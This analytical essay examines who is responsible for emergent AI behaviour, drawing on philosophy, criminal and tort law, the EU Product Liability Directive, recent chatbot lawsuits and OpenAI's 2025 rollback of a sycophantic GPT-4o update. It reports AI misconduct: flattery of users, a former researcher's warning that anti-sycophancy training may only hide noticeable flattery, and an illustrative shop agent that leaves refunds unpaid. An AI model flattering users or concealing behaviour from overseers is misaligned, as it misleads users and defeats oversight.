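Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, accept that some systems behave as if they had intentions, and propose a way to measure how far they do. They score five features from 0 to 4: whether the system pursues a stable objective, anticipates consequences, starts tasks unprompted, persists over time, and matches its means to its ends. The average determines the system's level. Suppose the shop's agent scores 3, 1, 1, 1 and 3, for an average of 1.8, which puts it at level 1. The shop can make the agent more purposeful by changing a setting. If it lets the agent remember earlier conversations and the score for persistence rises to 3, the average becomes 2.2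 and the agent moves to level 2.

Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet validated the test. Even if it works, the shop has designed a capacity to pursue goals, not everything the agent does with it. They also concede that in highly autonomous systems harm may come from a chain of actions that no single person specified or expected. Developers may then lack the state of mind that the law requires, and users may be too far removed from the decisions. They write that responsibility breaks down in such cases rather than passing to the machine.

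In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a fully automated car factory that starts when a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots improvise a substitute that was not in the plans. Calderonio grants that blaming everything on the person who pressed the button may be too much. But he argues that the robots did not decide to adapt, because adapting was part of the program that the person started. Likewise, a commander chooses whether to activate an autonomous weapon and can foresee that it may make mistakes. Calderonio claims only that this narrows the gap in responsibility.

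The button shows that somebody could have prevented the result, but not that she should have. A new employee who presses it on her first morning may not know what the robots do when parts are missing.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) named the gap that Calderonio hopes to narrow. Matthias argues that blame is fair only if the person knew the relevant facts and could choose freely. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what to expect. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement, because no manual can list what it will do.

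Matthias describes lifts in an office tower that learn from the flow of passengers. One of them leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use. The manufacturer might even be able to prove that waiting times will reach their minimum in the long run. But a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so a better engineer would not have prevented the long wait. A person can't always supervise such machines either, because they may be too fast or have more information than she does.

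Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame someone anyway. Society can either give up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

Hilbert would reply that the manufacturer chose a learning process and could know its odds. Matthias anticipates this in a footnote. He writes that even if 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance, this does not rule out a particular error, so it does not help settle who is responsible. He accepts that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but treats that as a separate matter.

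Matthias and Hilbert disagree about how precisely a person must foresee a harm before it is fair to blame her. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. The manufacturer could certainly have foreseen that a robot moving around a flat might hit somebody, but it could hardly have foreseen the gallop. Hilbert asks only whether the *category* of harm was foreseeable, so his case is easier to make when the category is broader. If the category is broad enough, every harm counts as foreseeable, and the test no longer separates careful people from careless ones.

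### Whether there is a gap

Recent work extends Matthias's worry to AI agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does, so it is hard to blame any one of them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that the rapid spread of such agents could produce a great deal of activity for which no one is responsible. These concerns are serious, but a party with incomplete control can still be responsible. The shop cannot determine each of its agent's replies, but it could have ended the pattern for 20,000 dollars.

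Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call Matthias a fatalist and contrast him with "deflationists", who see no new problem. Simpson and Müller are among the deflationists. They observed in 2016 that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions. People accept that nobody is to blame for such collapses, and could accept the same about AI failures if the makers kept the risk as low as technically feasible.

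Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable precautions for AI, and that engineers should not settle it alone. But they don't share Matthias's pessimism. Large bureaucracies made it hard to find a culprit long before machines could learn, and a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour can be to blame for that decision.

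They also divide the gap into four kinds. There may be nobody to blame, people may be unable to explain their decisions to one another, public bodies may be unable to explain theirs to citizens, or the people involved may not see preventing harm as their job. The last is easy to imagine at the shop, where everyone watches the count of closed tickets and nobody is assigned to find out what happened to the customers.

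*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) lists several positions between the extremes. One treats responsibility as a forward-looking duty to put things right, which someone can have without deserving blame for what went wrong.

### Designed, or only answerable for

Hilbert and Matthias can both be right, because Hilbert is mainly tracing causes and Matthias is asking whether blame is fair. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) treat causing a result as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. The person must also have had a practical choice not to cause it and have been able to reasonably foresee it. Hilbert's chain of choices establishes the first condition, causation, for many people, including investors who have never heard of the shop.

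The chain also doesn't show that anyone aimed at the result. Hilbert describes an AI system's output as "a composite of layered human intents", but intended parts can add up to an unintended whole. If all six guests at a shared dinner choose to bring dessert, there is no main course, though nobody intended that. Similarly, the shop may have to answer for the lost refunds without having planned them.

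Calling every pattern "designed" also hides important differences. Imagine three shops whose AI agents each leave 900 refunds a month unpaid. At the first, an engineer with a grudge secretly rewards the agent for making customers give up. At the second, nobody considers what happens when a customer stops replying. The third tests its agent carefully, but an update from the developer changes the agent's tone in a way that no reasonable test would have caught. All three patterns result from human choices, so on this view all three are "designed", and the word doesn't distinguish sabotage from negligence or bad luck. Rehak's version has the same problem because it counts even errors as results of design decisions.

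Hilbert's grades do separate the three cases. The engineer acted with purpose, the second shop was negligent, and the third shop was neither. But the grades depend on what people wanted and knew, which an investigator would need to learn whether or not she accepted that every behaviour is designed. Tracing the choices still helps her find out whom to ask. It also protects junior staff. Porter and colleagues warn that blame tends to fall on the person nearest to the machine, who often had little power to change it.

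For the third shop's customers, Hilbert suggests that pooled funds could pay people when the cause is uncertain. His model is the American fund for vaccine injuries, which makes about 60 percent of its awards through settlements, without any finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Matthias notes that societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Both positions therefore allow for compensating victims, even if the two disagree about whom to blame.

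### Why Layer 4 matters most for toleration

Most of the choices at Layers 0 to 2 come before launch, when an emergent pattern is at most foreseeable. Layer 4 continues for as long as the system runs, so an operator's grade can rise even if the system doesn't change. The shop may have been only negligent in month 1, but its grade rose to knowledge in month 4, once the manager had read the dashboard and left the agent alone.

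Matthias's argument is also much weaker at this point. Suppose his lift strands people on the 34th floor every Monday for two months, and the building's manager has the log. The manufacturer still could not have predicted this, but the manager can now predict next Monday's delay. If she can also switch the lift back to a fixed schedule, she has the control that Matthias requires. A responsibility gap can therefore exist at launch and close once someone with the power to act learns of the pattern. His footnote about statistics does not excuse her, because her decision concerns the pattern and she need not know who will be waiting.

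Calderonio's button is a better comparison for this stage than his factory, which cannot stop until it has finished a car or failed. The shop can switch off its agent at any time, so letting it run for another month is much like pressing the button again, this time with the figures available.

The gap may remain if no one who knows about the pattern can change it. For instance, the shop may see the pattern while only the developer can change it, and neither talks to the other. The gap may also remain if nobody checks for the pattern, though the operator can then be at fault for not checking.

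Hilbert describes Layer 4 results as "ratified or corrected after the fact", but the shop may have done neither if nobody there ever made a decision. The grade of knowledge fits this case because it requires awareness, not approval. Hilbert also assigns Layer 4 to both users and operators, but a customer who has lost one refund cannot know about the other 899, so at the shop the duty falls almost entirely on the people who can see the dashboard.

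## How law treats results that were foreseen but not wanted

The *Model Penal Code*, from which Hilbert takes his grades of responsibility, gives "designed" the same meaning as "purposely", so under the Code a person who only foresaw a result did not design it. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Code in 1962. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose rules on mental states the Code has influenced.

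Product law uses the word "design" very differently from criminal law. A "design defect" is a dangerous feature of a product's plan, and an injured person can prove one without showing that anybody wanted the danger or even noticed it. A criminal court could therefore treat the online shop's lost refunds as undesigned, even though a similar flaw in a car would be a design defect. Most legal rules don't use the label and depend instead on what a person wanted, knew or should have noticed.

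### Four states of mind

A driver who hits someone could fall under any of the Code's four grades:

| State of mind | Definition for a result | A driver who hits someone |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's "conscious object" | Aims the car at an enemy |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Drives through a packed crowd to catch a train |
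| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Overtakes on a blind bend and hopes for the best |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | Reverses without thinking to look |

For the last two grades, the conduct must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. This makes negligence harder to prove under the Code than in an ordinary claim for compensation, where a lack of reasonable care is usually enough.

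If a law doesn't specify a state of mind, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. Proof of a higher grade always satisfies a lower one. A prosecutor who needs to prove only recklessness can therefore ignore whether the shop's manager wanted the savings. Her motive is decisive only if the offence requires purpose.

Under the Code, a failure to act is a crime only if the law defining the offence covers it or the person had some other legal duty to act. That limit might protect a manager who simply left the agent alone. But the shop also kept the agent running and sent customers to it, so a court would have to decide whether the case concerned the failure to fix the agent or its continued use.

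The Code's rule on possession covers something close to toleration. Possessing something counts as an act if the person was aware of her control over it for long enough to have been able to give it up. For example, a woman who finds a stranger's stolen bicycle in her garage has not yet acted, but keeping it for a week would count as an act. The rule covers objects, however, and courts do not have to extend it to the behaviour of software.

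### When foresight counts as intention

English judges spent decades deciding how much foresight amounts to intention. Lord Steyn recounts the history in the House of Lords' *R v. Woollin* (1998). In 1960 the court had ruled that a man who drove off with a policeman clinging to his car was taken to foresee whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Critics objected that this treated a foreseeable death as one the defendant had actually foreseen, and Parliament reversed the ruling in 1967. In 1974 the court considered a woman who had burned down a rival's house and killed the children inside. The three judges who upheld her murder conviction each set a different threshold: the harm had to be highly probable, probable, or a serious risk.

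Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious harm. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that these words blurred the line between intention and recklessness, quashed the murder conviction and substituted manslaughter. It said a jury should find intention in such cases only if serious harm was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant realised this.

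Lord Steyn accepted that the test would sometimes let a dangerous person escape a murder conviction. A terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the team sent to disarm it, for example, probably did not foresee that death as virtually certain. Lord Steyn thought manslaughter was an adequate alternative, since it can also carry a life sentence. He also noted that "intent" need not have the same meaning throughout criminal law, so a test for murder doesn't automatically apply to a shop that withholds money.

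It is also unclear whether foreseeing a virtual certainty is intention or only evidence of it. The question came up in 2003, after a group of youths robbed a young man and threw him off a bridge into a wide river. One of them testified that the victim had said he could not swim. According to a case summary by LCCSA, an association of London criminal defence solicitors, the Court of Appeal concluded that *Woollin* had not laid down a rule of substantive law. A jury may, but need not, find intention from such foresight.

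American courts go further when people sue for compensation. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a person intends a consequence if she acts with the purpose of producing it or knows that it is substantially certain to result. *Torture, Terrorism, and Torts* (Glashausser, 2019) describes a case that first-year law students learn. Brian Dailey, aged five, moved a lawn chair, and a woman fell. The trial court found that he had not meant her to fall and decided in his favour. The Supreme Court of Washington sent the case back to determine whether he had known with substantial certainty that she would fall.

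A person can be liable without expecting the full extent of the harm. CALI's *Intent*, a chapter of an online casebook, reprints a Louisiana case in which a welder sprayed gas from his torch between a colleague's legs to get his attention. The gas ignited and gave the colleague second-degree burns. The welder said he had meant no harm, but the court held that he only had to intend the contact or know that it was substantially certain. It ordered him and his insurer to pay $174,307.

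CALI also includes a case that resembles a tolerated pattern. Residents of northern Alabama sued the manufacturer 3M and others over chemicals that their factories discharged into the Tennessee River, thirteen miles upstream of a drinking-water intake. They alleged that the companies kept discharging the chemicals even though they knew tests were finding them in the treated water. 3M replied that it had never specifically intended to touch anyone. In 2016 a federal court refused to dismiss the claim for battery, the tort of unlawful touching, because the alleged facts allowed a reasonable inference of substantial certainty. The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what 3M knew.

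### Certain about the group, unsure about each person

The 3M case raises a problem for any system with many users, because the operator can be almost certain that some users will be harmed without being sure about any one of them. From month 4, each customer owed a refund has a 9 percent chance of losing it, so the shop can reasonably expect any given customer to be paid. But if the 10,000 cases are independent and the rate stays the same, the chance that fewer than 800 customers will lose their refunds in a month is well under one in a thousand.

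The official commentary to the *Restatement* would limit substantial certainty to cases where a person knows that she will harm a particular victim or someone in a small group within a limited area. Without such a limit, a builder who starts a large enough skyscraper would count as intending the worker injuries that statistics predict. The limit would exclude many harms that a chatbot causes among millions of users. In the 3M case, however, the court let the claim proceed even though the residents were suing on behalf of everyone supplied by several water utilities.

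An operator can move from one kind of knowledge to the other without changing the system. Suppose the shop discovers in month 6 that nearly all the lost refunds belong to people who use screen-reading software, because the agent's form doesn't work with it. The shop now knows which customers will lose their money, so it can no longer rely on the skyscraper comparison.

### The shop in months 1, 4 and 9

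The grades apply to the refund shop roughly as follows, leaving aside whether its conduct breaks any particular criminal law:

| | Likely grade | Was the loss practically certain to the shop? |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | None, or negligence if the risk was obvious enough | No |
| Month 4 | At least recklessness from first sight, rising to knowledge | Yes for the group once the figure looks stable |
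| Month 9 | Depends on whether the shop had reason to trust the fix | Not if the fix works |

A defence lawyer could argue that one bad month might have been an anomaly, so in month 4 the manager was aware of a risk but not practically certain of another 900 losses. Each further month with a similar figure would weaken that argument, and by month 7 or 8 it would be hard to take seriously. Proving purpose would still require evidence that she wanted the losses or relied on them.

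The fix in month 9 does not change what happened in the earlier months. But federal courts in the United States generally do not allow a claimant to use a later repair as proof of negligence or a defect, partly because this could discourage companies from making repairs. A claimant can use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a fix was feasible if the shop denies it. The price of 20,000 dollars would be useful evidence of feasibility.

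Many of the shop's customers don't need to prove what anyone there knew or intended. A customer with a contractual right to $40 can usually claim it in month 1 as well as in month 8. State of mind matters more when she wants additional damages, or when a public authority wants to punish the shop.

### A legal version of the retention test

American courts sometimes consider almost exactly the question behind the retention test when they apply constitutional law. In Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney (1979), a woman challenged a state law that gave military veterans priority for civil-service jobs. Over 98 percent of the veterans were men, and the legislators knew that the preference would keep women out of many posts.

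The Supreme Court upheld the law, holding that a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of the consequences. The decision-maker must have "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action because of its harmful effects on a group, not merely in spite of them.

The word "reaffirmed" matters for tolerated behaviour because it means a purpose can arise after the original decision. A legislature that passed a law innocently and later renewed it in order to exclude women would have a discriminatory purpose. If the shop were a public authority and its agent mostly refused refunds to one ethnic group, the manager's knowledge of the pattern would not be enough to prove a discriminatory purpose under this rule. A claimant would need evidence that she kept the agent because it disadvantaged that group.

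This demanding test applies to claims that the state discriminated on purpose. Other laws against discrimination cover discriminatory effects, as in Mobley's case against the software company Workday, discussed below.

### What an operator should have found out

An operator cannot tolerate a pattern it never sees, but courts can treat people as if they had known what they would have learned by taking reasonable care. This is called *constructive knowledge*. In a classic case from 1911, the highest court of Massachusetts considered a passenger who had slipped on a banana peel at a railway station. Witnesses described the peel as black, dry and gritty, which suggested that it had been there long enough for the staff to find it.

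A claimant usually has to show that the danger was discoverable, that it existed for long enough to be found and removed, and that the defendant had a duty to look. Suppose the shop's dashboard shows the lost refunds in month 4, but the manager doesn't open it until month 6. A court could find that she should have known about them in month 5, even though she didn't.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because anyone walking through a station can see a banana peel, whereas the refund pattern appears only when someone compares closed tickets with payments. An operator may store millions of conversations containing a pattern that nobody has thought to count. A court would have to decide which patterns a careful operator would check for, with much less experience to draw on than it has with hazards on floors. Constructive knowledge also normally supports a finding of negligence, but it does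 not show that the operator saw the pattern and accepted it.

### Taking care not to know

People sometimes avoid learning a fact so that they can deny knowing it. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a company that had done this with a patent. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to make a deep fryer for an American customer, so it bought one made by the French company SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The fryer had no American patent markings because Pentalpha had bought it in Hong Kong. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. He did not find SEB's patent and reported no problem.

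The law at issue required Pentalpha to know that the sales it encouraged infringed a patent. A lower court had ruled that deliberately disregarding a known risk was a form of knowledge. The Supreme Court of the United States considered this too lenient a standard, but upheld the judgment against Pentalpha on the ground of *wilful blindness*, which has two requirements:

1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
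2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the court had never before applied this criminal-law doctrine to a civil patent case, and that the standard could affect every federal criminal case that involves knowledge.

The manager at the shop would probably meet both requirements for wilful blindness if an engineer warned her that silent customers were losing their refunds and she removed the count from the dashboard. She might also meet them if she hired an outside auditor but concealed that silence counts as closure, much as Pentalpha withheld information from its lawyer. A manager who never wonders about the silent customers is not wilfully blind, though she may be negligent.

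The *Model Penal Code* has a related rule that is easier for prosecutors to meet. Someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless she actually believes that it doesn't. The prosecutor need not prove that she took steps to avoid finding out. But the rule covers only existing facts, such as the money that customers have already lost, and knowledge of a future result still requires practical certainty.

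Wilful blindness is difficult to apply to AI because operators have good reasons not to collect some information. A company may delete conversations to protect its users' privacy, which also prevents it from finding harmful patterns in them. Whether it meets the second requirement would then depend on why it deleted them. Within a company, an engineer may also suspect a problem while an executive who has not heard of it cuts the monitoring budget.

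### Ratifying an agent's act

Agency law deals with people who act on behalf of others. A business is normally bound by what its agent does within the agent's authority. It can also *ratify* an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards, and the law then treats the act as if it had been authorised.

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a business can be bound by an unauthorized act that it later approves, provided the agent acted, or claimed to act, on its behalf. The business must generally know the important facts, and it can approve the act either expressly or through conduct that reasonably implies consent. Suppose a salesman without authority sells a company's old van for $5,000. If the owner learns about the sale and keeps the money, she can't later claim the sale was invalid. Silence can also count as approval where a person who objected would be expected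 to speak up.

The shop kept its savings of 24,000 dollars a month while knowing where they came from, which looks very much like ratification. But ratification fits an AI agent less well than the shared word "agent" suggests. A legal agent is a person or an organisation, and the *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If so, the shop is already answerable for what its agent tells customers and has nothing to ratify. Ratification also concerns past acts. By keeping the savings from month 4, the shop might accept what happened that month, but it does not automatically authorise the losses of month 5.

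Hilbert uses "ratification" more broadly, to mean the responsibility that continues after deployment. He compares it to a cyberbullying case which, on his reading, gave parents a continuing duty to supervise their child once they knew about the child's harmful conduct online. The comparison shows why notice matters, but a company can withdraw its software, and parents have no equivalent option. If anything, this makes the company's inaction harder to excuse.

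### The dog that has bitten before

The rule for dangerous animals may be the closest older parallel to an emergent pattern, because nobody designs a dog's bad habits. Under the traditional American rule, the keeper of a domestic animal is liable for the harm it does if:

1. the animal has a dangerous tendency that is abnormal for its kind;
2. the keeper knows or has reason to know of this tendency;
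3. the harm results from it.

If these conditions are met, the keeper is liable however careful she was. A dog that regularly lunges at visitors can put its owner on notice before it bites anyone, so the saying lawyers sometimes use, that every dog gets one free bite, is misleading. Some American states go further and make owners liable for the first bite even without such warning.

This rule suggests a simple approach to AI. Before the operator learns of a dangerous habit, an injured person would have to prove carelessness. After that, the operator would have to pay for any harm the habit caused, even if it had not been careless. The shop would be liable in this way from month 4.

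The condition that the tendency be abnormal causes the most trouble. Courts know roughly how an ordinary dog behaves, but it is hard to say what is abnormal for a chatbot. Many language models flatter their users and invent facts. If these habits are normal for such models, the traditional rule would not cover them, even if they do great harm and the operator knows about them well. The rule also developed mainly for physical injuries. And the keeper of a dog usually controls the whole animal, while the shop can't retrain the model it rents.

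### Defects without intent

An injured person doesn't have to prove the manufacturer's state of mind in a product liability claim. American courts mostly use one of two tests for a design defect, and some use both.

The American Law Institute's version of the *risk-utility test* treats a product's design as defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. Suppose a heater falls over and starts a fire because it has no switch to turn it off when it tips. A claimant could show that such a switch would have cost $2, prevented the fire and left the heater working just as well. The test is the same whether the engineers rejected a switch or never thought of one.

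Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well when people have clear expectations, for example that a parked car will not catch fire. People are still forming their expectations of chatbots, and a company that advertises its chatbot as a caring companion may raise them.

The two tests can lead to different results for an emergent pattern. Suppose a home assistant gradually learns to give shorter answers because users prefer them, and begins to omit warnings about mixing cleaning products. An ordinary user would expect the warnings, so the product probably fails the consumer-expectations test. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant would need to offer an alternative design, such as a rule that preserves safety warnings when the assistant shortens an answer, and show that this particular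 kind of risk was foreseeable. The manufacturer may reply that nobody could have predicted which words the assistant would drop, but that reply no longer works for later versions once its engineers have seen the omissions in the logs.

American courts have not settled whether software is a product. According to Hilbert, most have examined individual features and avoided deciding whether a whole service counts as a product. The shop's customers would gain little either way, because their loss is a refund, and product liability mainly covers injury and property damage.

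### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether people buy it on a device or use it over the internet. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity.

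A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning or acquire new features after release. The recitals, which explain the directive's aims, add that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm the behaviour causes, so not having expected the behaviour is a poor defence.

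Under the older rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when it released the product. The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else. A developer that can still change a model therefore cannot defend itself by showing that a dangerous behaviour first appeared six months after launch. A substantial change to a product, whether from an update or the system's own learning, can also count as placing a new product on the market.

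Manufacturers still have a defence for dangers that could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The relevant time now includes the whole period in which the product remained under their control. An emergent pattern might be undiscoverable at launch, but the defence becomes much harder to use once the pattern appears in the manufacturer's own logs.

A court can also order a company to disclose relevant documents to a claimant, and presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

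These rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. They do not cover purely financial losses, so the refund customers would get nothing under them. The recitals also exclude information as such from the meaning of "product", so lawyers may argue about whether a chatbot's harmful answer is defective software or merely bad information.

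An injured person in an EU country will sue under national law, which member states must bring into line with the directive by 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law to do this in September 2025. The directive leaves countries little room to vary the main rules, but under certain conditions they can make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable dangers. This choice could determine who pays for the first injuries caused by emergent patterns.

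### Garcia, Raine and Mobley

American courts have begun to apply the older rules to AI systems, mostly in preliminary rulings. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that the company and its founders knew, or should have known, that their product was dangerous for children. She also sued Google, alleging that its employees had earlier warned about the risks of the underlying technology.

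In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. Hilbert reports that the judge declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which the Constitution might have protected. The judge allowed product claims about defects in the app but not about the ideas or expressions in it, a narrower ruling than Hilbert suggests in citing the case as one that treated an entire chatbot as a product. In January 2026 the companies and the family told the court that they had agreed to settle. The court never determined whether the app was defective or what the companies had known.

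The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California court that August. As evidence of what the company knew, they say its own monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had intentionally weakened its safeguards before his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in November, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether the family's allegations were true.

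A manager reads the shop's dashboard, but software can flag a dangerous message without anyone seeing it. If the law required a person to know, an operator could protect itself by leaving its warnings unread. Constructive knowledge is a better standard, because a company that installs a detector for dangerous conversations has recognised the danger and can reasonably be expected to check the results. Even so, an unread warning is weaker evidence of intention than one that an employee read and dismissed.

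In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes software that screens job applicants, after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its products. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed his claims of *disparate impact* to proceed. Such claims concern unjustified differences in results, and Mobley can win them without proving that Workday wanted or knew of the differences.

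Hilbert says the company in this case was "held liable as a principal" for its AI agent. The 2024 ruling was narrower. The judge decided only that the claims could continue, and she treated Workday itself as the "agent" because it was performing a task for employers that they would otherwise have done themselves. In May 2025 she allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, again without deciding whether the software had discriminated against them.

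## What rapid rollbacks show about operators' intentions

Courts can order a company to hand over its e-mails, but customers and journalists usually have to judge an operator by what it does in public. They can often see how long a bad behaviour lasts. An operator that removes the behaviour within days probably never wanted it, while one that leaves it alone for months has probably accepted it.

An operator that likes a behaviour has little reason to remove it quickly, so a rapid rollback is some evidence that the operator didn't want it. But operators also hurry when they are getting press coverage, and move slowly when a repair is difficult. The history of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025, shows how much these circumstances can matter.

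### How the sycophantic update passed its tests

Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good. In an *A/B test*, which gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. The only evidence against it was that OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy. OpenAI launched the update, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

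None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company knew about the problem. Its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, discourages flattery. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

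Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and the company A/B-tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, which employees came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Return rate had become an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT.

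The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone disliked HH, finding it too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish with praise. Three employees said that the team set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy before launch, unless the Slack discussion never became part of the formal testing. If the employees are right, some people at OpenAI had identified the sycophancy before the public saw it.

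The programmer Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule its expert testers. The decision is also evidence that the company wanted a model people liked and returned to, and that it accepted some risk that they liked it for a bad reason. Accepting that risk is very different from wanting the model to flatter people who were making dangerous decisions.

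Users noticed the change immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users flooded social media with such examples. Willison mentions in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists who wanted to cover the story contacted him.

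OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, three days after the launch began, and started the rollback on Monday 28 April. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said were the old and new prompts. The old one told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and avoid flattery. OpenAI did not confirm the wording, but one of its model designers said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

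OpenAI put most of the blame on changes to the model's training, including a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### The version OpenAI went back to

The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, so the rollback is weaker evidence than it seems that the company did not want a sycophantic model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

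OpenAI therefore treated two versions with the same fault very differently. It withdrew HH within days and made GG the default again. HH was probably worse, and it had also caused a public scandal. GG had produced quieter warnings. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling e-mails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer later said that this had brought the behaviour to the company's attention.

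The choice of GG suggests that OpenAI would tolerate some flattery to keep a more capable model, but it doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the flattery. On the retention test, the answer would depend on whether the company would have removed GG's flattery if it could have kept the improvements. An outsider who looked only at the speed of the rollback would miss this question, because it concerns what the company kept.

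Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of a behaviour a rollback has removed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted three months later that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and not arranged independent checks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that a company that trains a model not to be sycophantic may only teach it to avoid flattery that people would notice. If that happened, complaints would stop even though the behaviour continued.

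### Why GPT-4o came back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which was less likely to agree with users and would challenge delusional ideas. Many users missed the old model, and some said that the new one was colder and that they felt as if they had lost a friend. Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some features of GPT-4o, and the company restored it within a week, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports.

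According to OpenAI (2026), some paying customers had said they needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. A person can be warm without being sycophantic, but GPT-4o was both, so OpenAI could not bring back its warmth without some risk of sycophancy.

Public pressure pushed OpenAI in opposite directions within four months. It withdrew a flattering model in April after users protested, then restored a warm one in August after users protested its removal. Both decisions are consistent with a company that mainly wants to satisfy its users, whatever it thinks of sycophancy.

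OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of daily users, so this was probably a few hundred thousand people, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes a revolt by passionate fans. This time OpenAI did not give in. Removing a model despite users' protests is stronger evidence of a company's own preferences than removing it because of them, but the decision had also become easier. Nearly everyone had moved to newer models, to which OpenAI had added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and GPT-4o remained available to businesses that build products on OpenAI's models.

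### Other companies that acted quickly

The same pattern of bad behaviour, public complaint and quick action occurs at other companies:

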